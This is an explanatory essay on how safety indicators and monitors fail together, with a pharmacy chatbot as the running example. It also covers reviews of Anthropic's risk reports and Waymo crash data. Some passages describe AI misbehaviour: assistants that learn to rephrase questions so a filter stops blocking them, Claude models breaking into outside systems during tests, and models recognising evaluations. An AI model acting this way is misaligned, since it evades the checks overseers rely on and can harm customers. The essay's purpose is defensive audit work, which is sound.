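A pharmacy whose AI assistants keep shared notes should still consider the risk that different indicators will fail together. Suppose one copy of the assistant records that customers close the chat sooner when it leaves out the advice to see a pharmacist, and other copies start leaving it out too. If some copies also learn from the notes to rephrase questions that the filter blocks, the shared notes will have undermined two assumptions, that the assistants give this advice and that the filter works. The complaint rate may not change.

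### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose the pharmacy adds a second complaint classifier from another company, which reads the same complaints with the same instructions. In the earlier example, 200 dangerous answers led to ten complaints, and staff misfiled two of them, so eight reached the dosing count. If the second classifier correctly files one of those two, the count rises to nine, and if it correctly files both, the count rises to ten. It can't count the other 190 dangerous answers because they never led to a complaint.

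A rescue rate of one half is a guess. Nobody seems to have measured overlap between complaint classifiers, and the Fréchet bounds allow anything from no overlap to complete overlap. The results above point towards the upper end of that range. In the coding experiment, 55% of cross-supplier pairs failed on identical inputs, and Kim and colleagues' data showed only a few points' difference between suppliers. Until the pharmacy has figures from its own complaints, I would not multiply the two miss rates in its safety case.

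The second classifier should be recorded as an improvement to one step in measuring the complaint rate, and the filter should still be treated as an assumption with a single indicator. The second classifier doesn't help detect faults earlier on the path, such as a hidden complaint link or customers who can't recognise a wrong dose.

A pharmacist's check of sampled answers provides much more evidence, even when the same supplier's software draws the sample, but she has to sample the right conversations. If she checks 500 answers a month from all 200,000 conversations, she would expect to find a dangerous one only every other month. If 10,000 of those conversations are about doses and she draws all 500 answers from them, she would expect to find about ten a month.

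## Finding hidden sharing and testing whether a quiet metric still works

A safety case lists indicators by name, so a reader can't tell that two of them draw on the same complaints. Suppose the pharmacy adds an indicator called the flag rate. A language model reads every message in the complaint log and flags those about medical advice. An alarm goes off above 0.5 flags per 10,000 conversations, which is 10 flags in a month with 200,000 conversations. The pharmacy normally gets about 4 a month.

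The flag rate can catch a failure that the complaint rate misses. If the filter lets 200 dangerous answers through in a month, the earlier guesses imply about eight extra complaints in the log. The complaint rate rises only from 3.0 to 3.4, well below its threshold of 5, but the flags rise to about 12 and set off the new alarm. The pharmacy cites the flag rate for the assumptions about the filter, the leaflets and the pharmacists, so on paper each assumption now has two indicators.

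### Tracing each indicator to its source

An auditor can find out what the indicators share in five steps:

1. List every assumption and the indicators that the safety case cites for it.
2. For each assumption and indicator, name the event that would start the signal, meaning what somebody would see or do differently if the assumption failed. If there is no such event, cross the indicator out for that assumption.
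3. Follow the signal from the event to the alarm. Write down who reports it, who or what classifies it, where the record is stored, what the software divides the count by, which threshold applies and who reads the result.
4. For each entry, ask what feeds it and who can change it, and add the answers to the trace. Stop at things the organisation has no influence over.
5. Mark every entry that appears in more than one trace.

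Step 2 already shortens the pharmacy's list, because violations of the assumptions about adults and pharmacists don't lead to complaints. It removes the complaint rate for the assumption about adults and both indicators for the assumption about pharmacists. The safety case cited an indicator in eight places. Five of those remain, and two assumptions have no indicator.

The traces for the other three look like this:

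| Element | Complaint rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A customer gets a bad answer or sees someone else's order | A customer gets a bad answer |
| Reporter | The customer | The customer |
| Classifier | Support staff, who decide what counts as a complaint | Support staff, then the language model |
| Data store | Complaint log | Complaint log |
| Denominator | Conversation counter | Conversation counter |
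| Threshold | 5 per 10,000 | 0.5 per 10,000 |
| Reviewer | Customer-service manager | A pharmacist |

The two indicators share a dependency wherever their traces meet, which here means customers, support staff, the log and the counter. The support staff are easy to miss because an auditor working from the flag rate's description would enter only the language model as its classifier. But the model classifies only logged messages, and a message enters the log only after support staff treat it as a complaint. If they mistake a message about a wrong dose for a delivery question, it never reaches the model.

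Asking who can change each entry turns up more hidden sharing. The customer-service manager reads only the complaint rate but controls the complaint form, so the voucher scheme described earlier would quiet both indicators. The language model that flags complaints might come from the same supplier as the assistant's model, so a single update could weaken both the filter and the flagging.

Documents show the route the signal was meant to take, so the auditor should also pick a few real complaints and follow each one from the customer's message to the dashboard. A diagram of the system would not have shown the faulty record that kept 1,046 of Phoenix's waiting-list entries out of the central database, but checking individual entries in this way could have exposed it.

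### What happens when one element fails

With the traces finished, the auditor takes each element in turn and asks a leave-one-out question: if this element failed, which assumptions would have no indicator left? For the three assumptions that still have one, the answers are:

| Element that fails | Indicators lost | Assumptions left without one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' willingness or ability to report | Both | Filter, leaflets, customer data |
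| Support staff's sorting | Both | Filter, leaflets, customer data |
| Complaint log | Both | Filter, leaflets, customer data |
| Conversation counter | Both | Filter, leaflets, customer data |
| Threshold of 5, or the manager who reads the rate | Complaint rate | Customer data |
| Language model | Flag rate | None |
| Threshold of 0.5, or the pharmacist who reads the rate | Flag rate | None |

Before the pharmacy added the flag rate, a failure of any element on the complaint rate's route left all three assumptions without an indicator. Now the assumptions about the filter and the leaflets keep an indicator even if the complaint threshold is badly chosen or a manager ignores the alarm. A failure of any of the other four elements still leaves all three assumptions without one.

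The leave-one-out question finds only elements that do the damage alone. A fault tree also finds combinations. It is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and works down to the failures that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the failures below it must happen, and an OR gate means that one is enough. For the filter, the tree is small:

- **Top event:** the filter has failed and the violation goes unseen. Both of these must happen (AND):
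  - The complaint rate stays quiet. One failure is enough (OR): customers, support staff, log, counter, threshold of 5, or manager.
  - The flag rate stays quiet. One failure is enough (OR): customers, support staff, log, counter, language model, threshold of 0.5, or pharmacist.

The customers, the staff, the log and the counter appear on both branches, so a failure in any one of them causes the top event by itself. Otherwise, the top event requires one failure from each branch, and there are six such pairs. In one, a manager ignores the complaint rate while the language model misses the dosing complaints. Reliability engineers call each smallest sufficient combination of failures a minimal cut set, and a cut set with one member is a single point of failure.

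Suppose each of the nine elements has failed with probability 2%, independently of the others. The complaint rate is then dead with probability 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, and the flag rate with probability 1 − 0.98⁷, or 13.2%. The tree gives an 8.0% probability that both are dead, and the four shared elements alone account for 7.8%. Adding the flag rate therefore cuts the chance of missing a broken filter from 11.4% to 8.0%. Someone who assumed the two metrics failed independently would multiply their probabilities and get 1.5%.

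Even 8.0% is too optimistic for small violations, because the tree assumes the complaint rate can respond to them. The complaint rate raises an alarm only after 41 extra complaints, and on the earlier guesses only 4% of dangerous answers lead to a counted complaint. It therefore raises no alarm until the filter lets through about 1,025 dangerous answers a month, whereas the flag rate responds at about 175. Between 175 and 1,025, the complaint rate's branch of the tree is already true, so any one of the seven elements on the other branch can hide the violation on its own. An auditor should draw the tree for a stated size of violation, preferably the smallest one the pharmacy would want to know about.

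### Telling zero events from missing data

Once the audit has identified the single points of failure, the pharmacy has to check whether they are working. An empty mailbox may mean that nobody complained or that complaints aren't getting through, and a heartbeat check distinguishes the two. Each part of the route sends a short record at fixed times, even when it has nothing to report. For example, a record might show that the mailbox import ran at nine o'clock and found no new messages. If the record fails to arrive, the dashboard shows "no data" instead of zero. Computer operators have long monitored servers this way, and a safety case can adopt the method with little work.

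Counting each channel separately gives a cruder version of the same check. If 40% of the pharmacy's 60 monthly complaints come by email, about 0.8 arrive that way each day, and nearly half of all days should have none. If complaints arrive independently of one another, the probability of a whole week with no email complaints is about 0.4%, so a broken import should look suspicious within a week or so.

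Anthropic went much longer without noticing a gap of its own. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's second risk report on its own models, covering February to July 2026, says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively made its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons less favourable. A classifier flags nothing when it isn't running, but also when it runs and finds nothing to flag, so only a separate record that it had run would distinguish the two.

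Heartbeats cover only the parts that somebody has connected, so a monitor can send them regularly while agents it doesn't cover are running. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists another item from the same document, an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. The pharmacy would have this problem if it launched a phone app and customers complained in the app store, where the support desk never looks.

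The pharmacy can fix this by comparing the list of what it monitors with a list that somebody else keeps for another purpose. The supplier's monthly bill is a good choice because the supplier charges for every request to its model. If the bill doubles while the conversation counter stays level, some conversations are going uncounted. If the counter doubles and the bill doesn't, the counter is probably splitting conversations or counting automated traffic.

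### Seeded tests

A mailbox import can run on schedule and still drop every message with an attachment. Finding out whether an indicator responds requires an input that should trigger it. In a seeded test, the organisation creates a harmless violation or report and checks what happens to it.

Each month, a pharmacist outside the support team could invent ten complaints about wrong doses and send them by web form, email and phone from test accounts that the support staff don't know about. She then checks how many were logged and how many the language model flagged. If eight were logged and six of those were flagged, the staff failed to log two and the model missed two. Now and then she should send eleven, enough to cross the flag rate's threshold, and see whether anyone acts on the alarm. Afterwards, she has to subtract the invented complaints from the month's figures.

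A small test can miss a substantial failure rate. If the route catches 74% of complaints, all ten seeds will still arrive about one time in 20. Ten successes therefore rule out a catch rate below 74% at the usual 95% confidence level, but they don't rule out higher rates. To rule out a rate below 90%, she would need 29 successes in a row.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, which found all four known cases in which Claude models had broken into outside systems. Those cases served as seeds, although nobody planted them. A search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this result doesn't rule out a fairly poor search. Anthropic also says that all four happened in cybersecurity tests that one evaluation partner had built, where a misconfiguration connected Claude to the internet. Because the cases were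 so alike, finding them again is much weaker evidence that the search would catch a different kind of incident.

A seeded test checks only the part of the route after the seed goes in. The pharmacist's invented complaints skip the customers, where, by the earlier guesses, 95% of the signal disappears. The earlier calculation put the chance that a metric is dead at 16% after one silent period. Suppose a live metric always passes the test, and half of this 16% comes from faults the test would expose and half from customers who have stopped noticing or reporting. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 9%, and repeating the test every week would not lower it further.

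The pharmacy can't plant dosing errors to test whether customers report them, because that would mean giving real people wrong doses. It could instead show a few hundred customers a wrong closing time for the support line and count how many mention it. People spot a wrong closing time more easily than a wrong dose, so the result would probably be an upper limit on the share of dosing errors that get reported.

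Seeds also resemble violations that somebody has already thought of. People who recognise a test may handle it more carefully than a real complaint, so the test accounts have to stay secret. AI models can do something similar when they notice they are being evaluated.

Organisations have tried seeded tests on AI monitors as well as proposing them. METR (2026) sent a researcher to work inside Anthropic for weeks, acting as a misbehaving model to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

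### Comparing with an outside source

To check the part that seeds can't test, the pharmacy needs a count of the same harm from another source. Others have used this method for decades. The studies behind the 94% under-reporting figure for drug reactions compared voluntary reports with intensive monitoring of patients, and the inspectors in Phoenix compared the hospital's reported waiting times with patients' records.

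The pharmacy could ask its dispensing staff to note every case in which a customer mentions wrong dosing advice from the assistant. Suppose they note 20 cases in a month, the complaint log has 12, and 3 are in both. The log caught 3 of the 20 cases that the staff knew about, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all cases, there were about 80 that month, and the two lists together contain 29 of them. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

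The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. They probably aren't, since a customer who complains online may also be more likely to mention the problem at the counter. That would make the overlap larger than chance would produce, and the true number would be more than 80. Both lists also miss mistakes that customers don't notice, which a pharmacist reading a sample of answers could catch.

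### Meta-indicators

Ratiu and colleagues propose making some of this checking permanent through meta-indicators. There are eight of them, and each looks for a different sign that a set of indicators is failing:

- A loss occurs at the level of the whole system, and no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold.
- An indicator for a broad claim crosses its threshold, and none for the narrower claims beneath it had done so.
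- An indicator raises a new alarm before anyone has finished analysing the last one.
- Nobody can find a conclusive cause for an alarm.
- Alarms keep coming, but neither their pattern nor additional data explain what has changed.
- An indicator raises the same alarm again after the organisation has responded to it.
- Engineers revise the lower-level indicators, and the higher-level alarms still come as a surprise.
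- The organisation restricts how the system operates, and the alarms continue.

The first matters most here, because it turns a harmful event into a test of everything that should have given warning. Suppose a hospital informs the pharmacy that a customer took double the right dose on the assistant's advice. The pharmacy should deal with the filter, and then ask why neither the complaint rate nor the flag rate moved. Perhaps the customer complained and the staff misfiled the message, or nobody complained. The answer would show which elements in the trace had failed.

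But the meta-indicator works only if the pharmacy hears about losses by a route that the trace shows to be separate from the complaint log, such as a hospital, an insurer or a regulator. If the pharmacy learns of injured customers only through the complaint log, a log that has stopped working hides the losses as well as the warnings, and the meta-indicator stays quiet too.

The other seven are even more limited in this way, because each needs at least one indicator to have raised an alarm. None of the eight responds to a long silence, so they are good at exposing a set of indicators that gives late or confusing warnings but poor at exposing a set that gives none. A pharmacy worried about common-cause blindness could add a ninth, which fires when an indicator has raised no alarm for, say, six months and has not passed a seeded test in that time.

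All eight meta-indicators are still proposals. Ratiu and colleagues call the set an incomplete starting point and leave its validation to future work, so nobody has shown how often the indicators would fire in a real fleet or how many of the alarms would be useful.

### An outside judgement on a developer's methods

The pharmacy asks whether its complaint rate would have changed if there had been a violation, and a developer can ask the same about its whole method of assessing risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on goals their developers did not intend. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing, and that safeguards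 would probably mitigate much of the harm.

METR published an outside assessment of this argument on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the Risk Report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version of the report also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

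In terms of the formula for silence, the reviewers doubted the sensitivity of Anthropic's methods and relied mostly on a low prior probability of catastrophe. That probability rises as models become more capable, possibly without setting off any alarm.

METR had raised a similar doubt in March 2026, when it reviewed an earlier report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main disagreement was about how well the alignment assessment could detect misaligned behaviour. The model might have recognised that it was being tested in some cases, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

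This last reason is an argument from silence, and a later discovery shows its limits. In August, Anthropic found the fourth of its four break-ins, which an early version of Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. The incident had already happened when METR wrote its review, but Anthropic didn't know about it. This doesn't contradict METR's point, which was about public use. The break-in happened in a test without the usual safeguards, and Claude had been told that it was in a simulation. But it does show that a developer can take months to find out about a serious incident involving its model, so a few weeks without news should count for little.

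Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact parts of it, and did neither. In response to its feedback, the reviewers made small changes to wording and method but kept all their conclusions. The risk report concedes part of the criticism. It lists as limitations that models may recognise evaluations more often, and have stronger covert capabilities, than Anthropic believes.

The audit steps apply to the review too. METR brings different people to the question, but Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. That document is a single point of failure under the leave-one-out test, because the reviewers would have had no way to find any transcripts that Anthropic's search had missed. Direct access to records is a stronger check, as became clear when Anthropic found the missing batch of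 transcripts while gathering material for METR.

METR got much wider access for its next assessment, which concerned how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was low for the models of mid-July. It also judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The commentary on the August report mentions that Anthropic's best task-based evaluations in this area had saturated, which could cause a crossing to be missed. Once models score near the maximum, a more capable model can't score noticeably higher, so the metric goes quiet.

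METR's wider access did not extend to its readers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it could help competitors. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows outside readers where the gaps are, but they have to rely on METR's judgment of whether the missing evidence supports its conclusions.

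## Replacing one metric with several, and what that costs

After the audit, two of the pharmacy's assumptions had no indicator and the other three depended on one complaint log. To fix this, the pharmacy has to ask, for each assumption, what would show that it had failed. Leveson (2015) set out this method for engineered systems in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*.

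### Starting from the assumptions

Leveson defines a leading indicator as a warning sign that a safety-related assumption is broken or dangerously weak. Each indicator includes the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it no longer holds. She doubts that general indicators such as maintenance backlogs can provide these warnings, since decades of work on them have produced little progress.

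The mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 is one of her examples. Airliners carry a device that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers assumed that pilots would obey the device if a ground controller contradicted it, and that airlines would train them to do so. The wider system was also designed on the assumption that two controllers would be on duty. The Swiss control centre had for a while left one controller working alone at night, and the airline had long neglected the training. Checking the duty roster and the training programme could have revealed both problems before the accident, whereas a count of collisions would have revealed neither.

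An indicator can also measure conditions that could lead people to break an assumption. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA set up an independent authority to review safety decisions. Engineers might bypass it if reviews took too long, so Leveson suggests tracking review times. The pharmacy could likewise track the wait on its pharmacists' phone line, because customers who wait 20 minutes will stop calling.

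For the five assumptions, the pharmacy's list might look like this. The thresholds are invented.

| Assumption | Check and source | Alarm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users are adults | An outside identity service confirms the age of 500 random users a month | More than 5 minors | Require an age check before any dosing answer |
| The filter blocks dangerous dosing advice | Outside testers put 100 risky questions to the live assistant each week | More than 3 dangerous answers | Switch off dosing answers |
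| Answers match the current leaflets | A program compares stored leaflets with the manufacturers' current versions every day | Any leaflet two days out of date | Block answers about that medicine |
| Users check with a pharmacist | Pharmacists' call records show how many customers with dosing questions got in touch | Share falls by a quarter, or the wait exceeds 10 minutes | Restore the advice or add staff |
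| No customer sees another's data | A program compares the logged-in account with the owner of every order shown | One mismatch | Take order lookup offline |

None of these checks requires a customer to notice a mistake and complain. The last one detects the violation itself. The leaflet check is less direct because the assistant could have the right leaflet and still misquote it, so the pharmacy also needs the pharmacist's monthly comparison of 500 answers with the leaflets. The age check is also incomplete. Teenagers may close the window when asked for proof of age, so the pharmacy should count refusals separately and treat a rise in them as a warning.

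The five checks use different sources, and their alarms should go to more than one person.

### An aircraft that stays on the runway

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works through an example in which the accident count stays at zero while indicators on individual safeguards show rising risk. An aircraft steers itself along a runway, using a neural network that estimates its position from optical sensors. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. In the scenario, the aircraft is moving slowly on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility.

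One safeguard disengages the network when it can no longer be trusted, for instance because something obscures the runway markings. Another is emergency braking, which acts after the aircraft has drifted too far from the centreline. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Disengagement failed in 8 of 32 flight tests, so its estimated reliability at release is 24/32, or 75%. With the other safeguards, this gives a baseline risk of about 1.6 runway excursions per 100,000 taxi operations in these conditions.
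2. After release, the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner and lets the network stay engaged for longer. Disengagement then fails in 4 of 10 operations, above the indicator's threshold of 2.
3. Adding these results to the flight tests gives a reliability of 30/42, or 71.4%. The same four failures raise the estimated chance of obscured markings from 5% to 6.7%.
4. The estimated risk rises to about 2.4 excursions per 100,000 operations, 1.49 times the baseline.
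5. The operator then also lets the aircraft drift further before braking. The estimated reliability of braking is now about 96%, and the risk rises to about 24 per 100,000 operations, 15 times the baseline.

At the final rate, the operator should expect one excursion in about 4,200 operations, so the chance of getting through 1,000 operations without one is still 79%. Denney and Pai call this kind of change practical drift. People relax safeguards one at a time for good operational reasons, and the absence of accidents hides the growing risk.

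The risk categories that aviation regulators use would also have hidden the first step. After the change to disengagement, the scenario stayed in the "low" category, and only the ratio to the baseline showed an increase.

Denney and Pai insist that the definition of a failed disengagement must stay the same after the operator relaxes the safeguard. Otherwise the late disengagements would count as successes and the indicator would stop giving a warning. Leveson describes a case of this at the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, before the 1984 gas release. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, and so lost its early warning.

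The numbers are illustrative, and some are weaker than they look. The chance that disengagement fails rose by only about a seventh, from 25% to 28.6%, while the estimate for obscured markings rose by a third, so most of the 1.49 comes from the markings and not from the safeguard the operator relaxed. The example also counts the six other operations as successful disengagements, although it assumes that the markings were obscured in only four. Correcting this in either direction would raise the estimated risk. For the larger jump, the paper gives the 96% without the data behind it.

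Ten operations is also a very small sample. If disengagement still worked 75% of the time, four or more failures in ten would happen by chance 22% of the time. The alarm goes off at three failures, so it would go off in 47% of such periods even with no change in reliability. The threshold suits a more reliable safeguard than the one in the flight tests, and an operator who used it would soon learn to ignore the alarm.

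### Keeping one metric out of training and bonuses

The pharmacist's graded answers are very useful for improving the assistant, so the product team will want to train on them. If it does, a rising score will no longer show whether the answers have improved. User approval had the same problem in the GPT-4o update. At least one indicator should not be used for training, choosing between model versions, or setting bonuses.

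Each month the pharmacy could draw 500 new answers, seal a random 100, and give the product team the other 400. The pharmacist grades all 500 without knowing which are sealed. If the assistant has improved, later scores on both parts will rise. If the team has tuned it to particular questions or to the grader's habits, the team's part may rise to 98% while the sealed part stays at 92%. With these sample sizes, a six-point gap is about twice what chance would usually produce and would justify a closer look.

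If the same pharmacist grades both parts, an assistant that has learned to impress her will score well on both, so somebody else should occasionally regrade a few sealed answers. A sealed part of 100 answers is also too small to measure rare mistakes. If 2% of answers are dangerous, it will contain about two of them on average, and none in roughly one month in eight.

The team may still respond to an alarm from the sealed part. It should find and fix the cause, then wait for the next month's answers, rather than repeatedly adjusting the assistant until the score recovers.

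### What several indicators cost

Suppose each of the five indicators raises a false alarm in 5% of months, independently of the others. The probability of no false alarms in a given month is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so at least one false alarm occurs in about 23% of months, or nearly three months a year. With 20 indicators that share is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%.

False alarms occur in more months when the five indicators are independent. If all five always went off together, there would be a false alarm in only 5% of months, but they would then work as a single indicator. If the pharmacy chooses indicators that fail for different reasons, their false alarms will also come at different times.

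The 23% overstates the extra work. After a false alarm, the pharmacy has to check five assumptions if the alarm came from the complaint rate, but only one if it came from a narrow indicator. Both arrangements therefore cause an average of 0.25 unnecessary checks a month (0.05 × 5). The narrow indicators interrupt staff more often, though, and staff who have dealt with several false alarms may dismiss a real one.

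If stricter thresholds limited each indicator to a false alarm in only 1% of months, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month would fall back to 5%. The indicators would also miss more violations. Suppose a violation moves an indicator by three times its usual monthly variation, and that the variation follows a bell curve. The looser threshold catches this violation 91% of the time, and the stricter one 75%. The pharmacy would do better to prefer checks that hardly ever raise false alarms. An order shown to the wrong account is always a violation, and so is an outdated leaflet. If those two checks never raise false alarms, the chance of a false alarm from the remaining three is 14% at the looser threshold.

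Narrow indicators also need data that nobody collects yet. At three minutes each, 500 answers a month take a pharmacist 25 hours. The testers and the identity service also charge fees.

The added checks also reduce customers' privacy. People who only wanted to ask about cough medicine have to prove their age, and the pharmacy has to link chats with phone records to learn whether customers called a pharmacist. Both checks create new stores of sensitive data, which makes the assumption about customers' data harder to keep true. The pharmacy could keep only the results, such as "adult" or "called", and delete the rest, but then nobody could recheck a doubtful result.

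Dividing the data into narrow categories makes concentrated faults easier to detect, but it can hide faults spread across all categories because each has little data. Suppose ten of the 500 sampled answers (2%) are dangerous, and the pharmacy sorts the sample into 20 equal groups of medicines. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each group of 25 answers has an average of 0.5 dangerous ones. No group would stand out, although the total would. If all ten concern blood thinners, that group has 10 dangerous answers out of 25, and the problem is obvious.

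Leveson wants a set of indicators to include every check needed to prevent accidents and no others. NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 metrics a month just before it lost Columbia, and none helped to predict the loss. To choose among assumptions, she asks whether each could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime and how severe the result would be. She distrusts probability estimates for this purpose. Boeing, for example, assumed its 787 would have one battery failure in 10 million flight hours, but it had two in the first 52,000. Most assumptions about a chat assistant could plausibly fail, so in practice the choice would depend mainly on severity.

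### Overall crash rates and their critics

The drawbacks of using several metrics are reasons to keep a broad one, and self-driving cars provide the best evidence for doing so. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they were in 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

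Outsiders have reached similar conclusions from smaller samples. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the study found Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims that found 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

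Pooling crash types into one metric can give results after fewer miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), researchers found an 80% lower rate of crashes with reported injuries after 7.1 million miles, and published a breakdown into eleven crash types after 56.7 million. Some types still have too little data. For example, Waymo's cars were in 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected from human drivers, a difference that could easily be chance.

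A total such as the number of people hurt per mile is also easy to understand and hard to report selectively, whereas a company with 50 narrow indicators can publicise only the 30 that improved. The total includes crashes even if no engineer anticipated their causes.

Koopman and Widen (2024), an engineer and a lawyer, object to relying on such totals in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Their case has several parts:

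- A fair human baseline is difficult to construct. The death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest.
- Deaths are too rare to compare early. Americans die at a rate of about one per 74 million miles driven, and robotaxi companies then claimed one to three million miles each.
- All the cars run the same software, so one bad update could cause a cluster of severe crashes that the past record did not predict.
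- A lower total can conceal a transfer of risk. Total deaths might fall by half while everyone killed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

Koopman and Widen add that the law judges drivers by individual acts, so someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". Similarly, US regulators mostly order recalls for particular dangerous behaviours, whatever the vehicle's overall record.

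Waymo's more recent data resolve part of this problem. The company's comparison covers the kinds of road its cars use and adjusts for where in each city they drive, and the mileage has grown about a hundredfold. Deaths remain hard to compare because, at the national rate, only about four would be expected in 271 million miles.

The school-bus example, which Koopman and Widen thought too specific to be likely, partly happened the following year, though without any injuries. Waymo's account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then inferred that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring detected a case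 on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rising rate of such events. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses without causing any collisions, so the fault could not have shown up in the crash rate, but it did show up in a count of passed buses. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) also mentions evidence from outside the company: television footage from Atlanta and 19 cases documented by the school district in Austin, Texas.

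The update did not end the problem. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, and that the regulator is now examining whether the fix was adequate. One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator. So the count of passed buses was a shared metric, covering one assumption about the software and another about the people who advise it. Waymo would need to check a sample of the assistants' answers to tell which assumption had failed.

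Waymo's headline reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92% in the data through December 2025, 94% in March 2026 and 95% in June. These are running totals, so even a serious new fault would take a long time to change them. They also leave out freeways. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive into closed freeway construction zones, according to an NHTSA notice, and a crash there would not have been counted in the comparison.

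The two sides disagree less than the title of Koopman and Widen's paper suggests. Koopman and Widen call a lower net risk "necessary but insufficient", and Waymo describes its crash comparison as retrospective validation and says it judges readiness through its safety case. They mainly disagree about how much a narrow failure should count against a good overall result. Five human drivers passed the same Austin bus that January morning, and advocates of early deployment can fairly say that holding back cars over such failures might lead to more deaths. But that is an argument about whether the cars should be on the road, and it gives no reason to stop counting the school buses they pass.

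### When a shared metric is acceptable

A shared metric is acceptable as a backstop when each important assumption also has a narrower indicator with a different source. API's RP 754 does this by pairing release counts with safeguard checks. The pharmacy can keep its complaint rate on the same terms. Its safety case should list the rate as a check for unanticipated harms, not as the indicator for the filter or any of the other four assumptions. The rate can also serve as a meta-indicator when compared against the narrow indicators.

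A shared metric is also acceptable as the only check on minor assumptions, such as that the assistant gives the right opening hours, uses polite language and quotes delivery times correctly. Since one fault can hide violations of all these assumptions at once, the pharmacy has to judge them together by asking what would happen if they had all been false for six months without anyone noticing. In this case, some customers would be annoyed. But if the assumptions about the filter and the pharmacists were both false, a dangerous dose could reach a customer with nobody left to catch it, so neither should have a shared metric as its only check.
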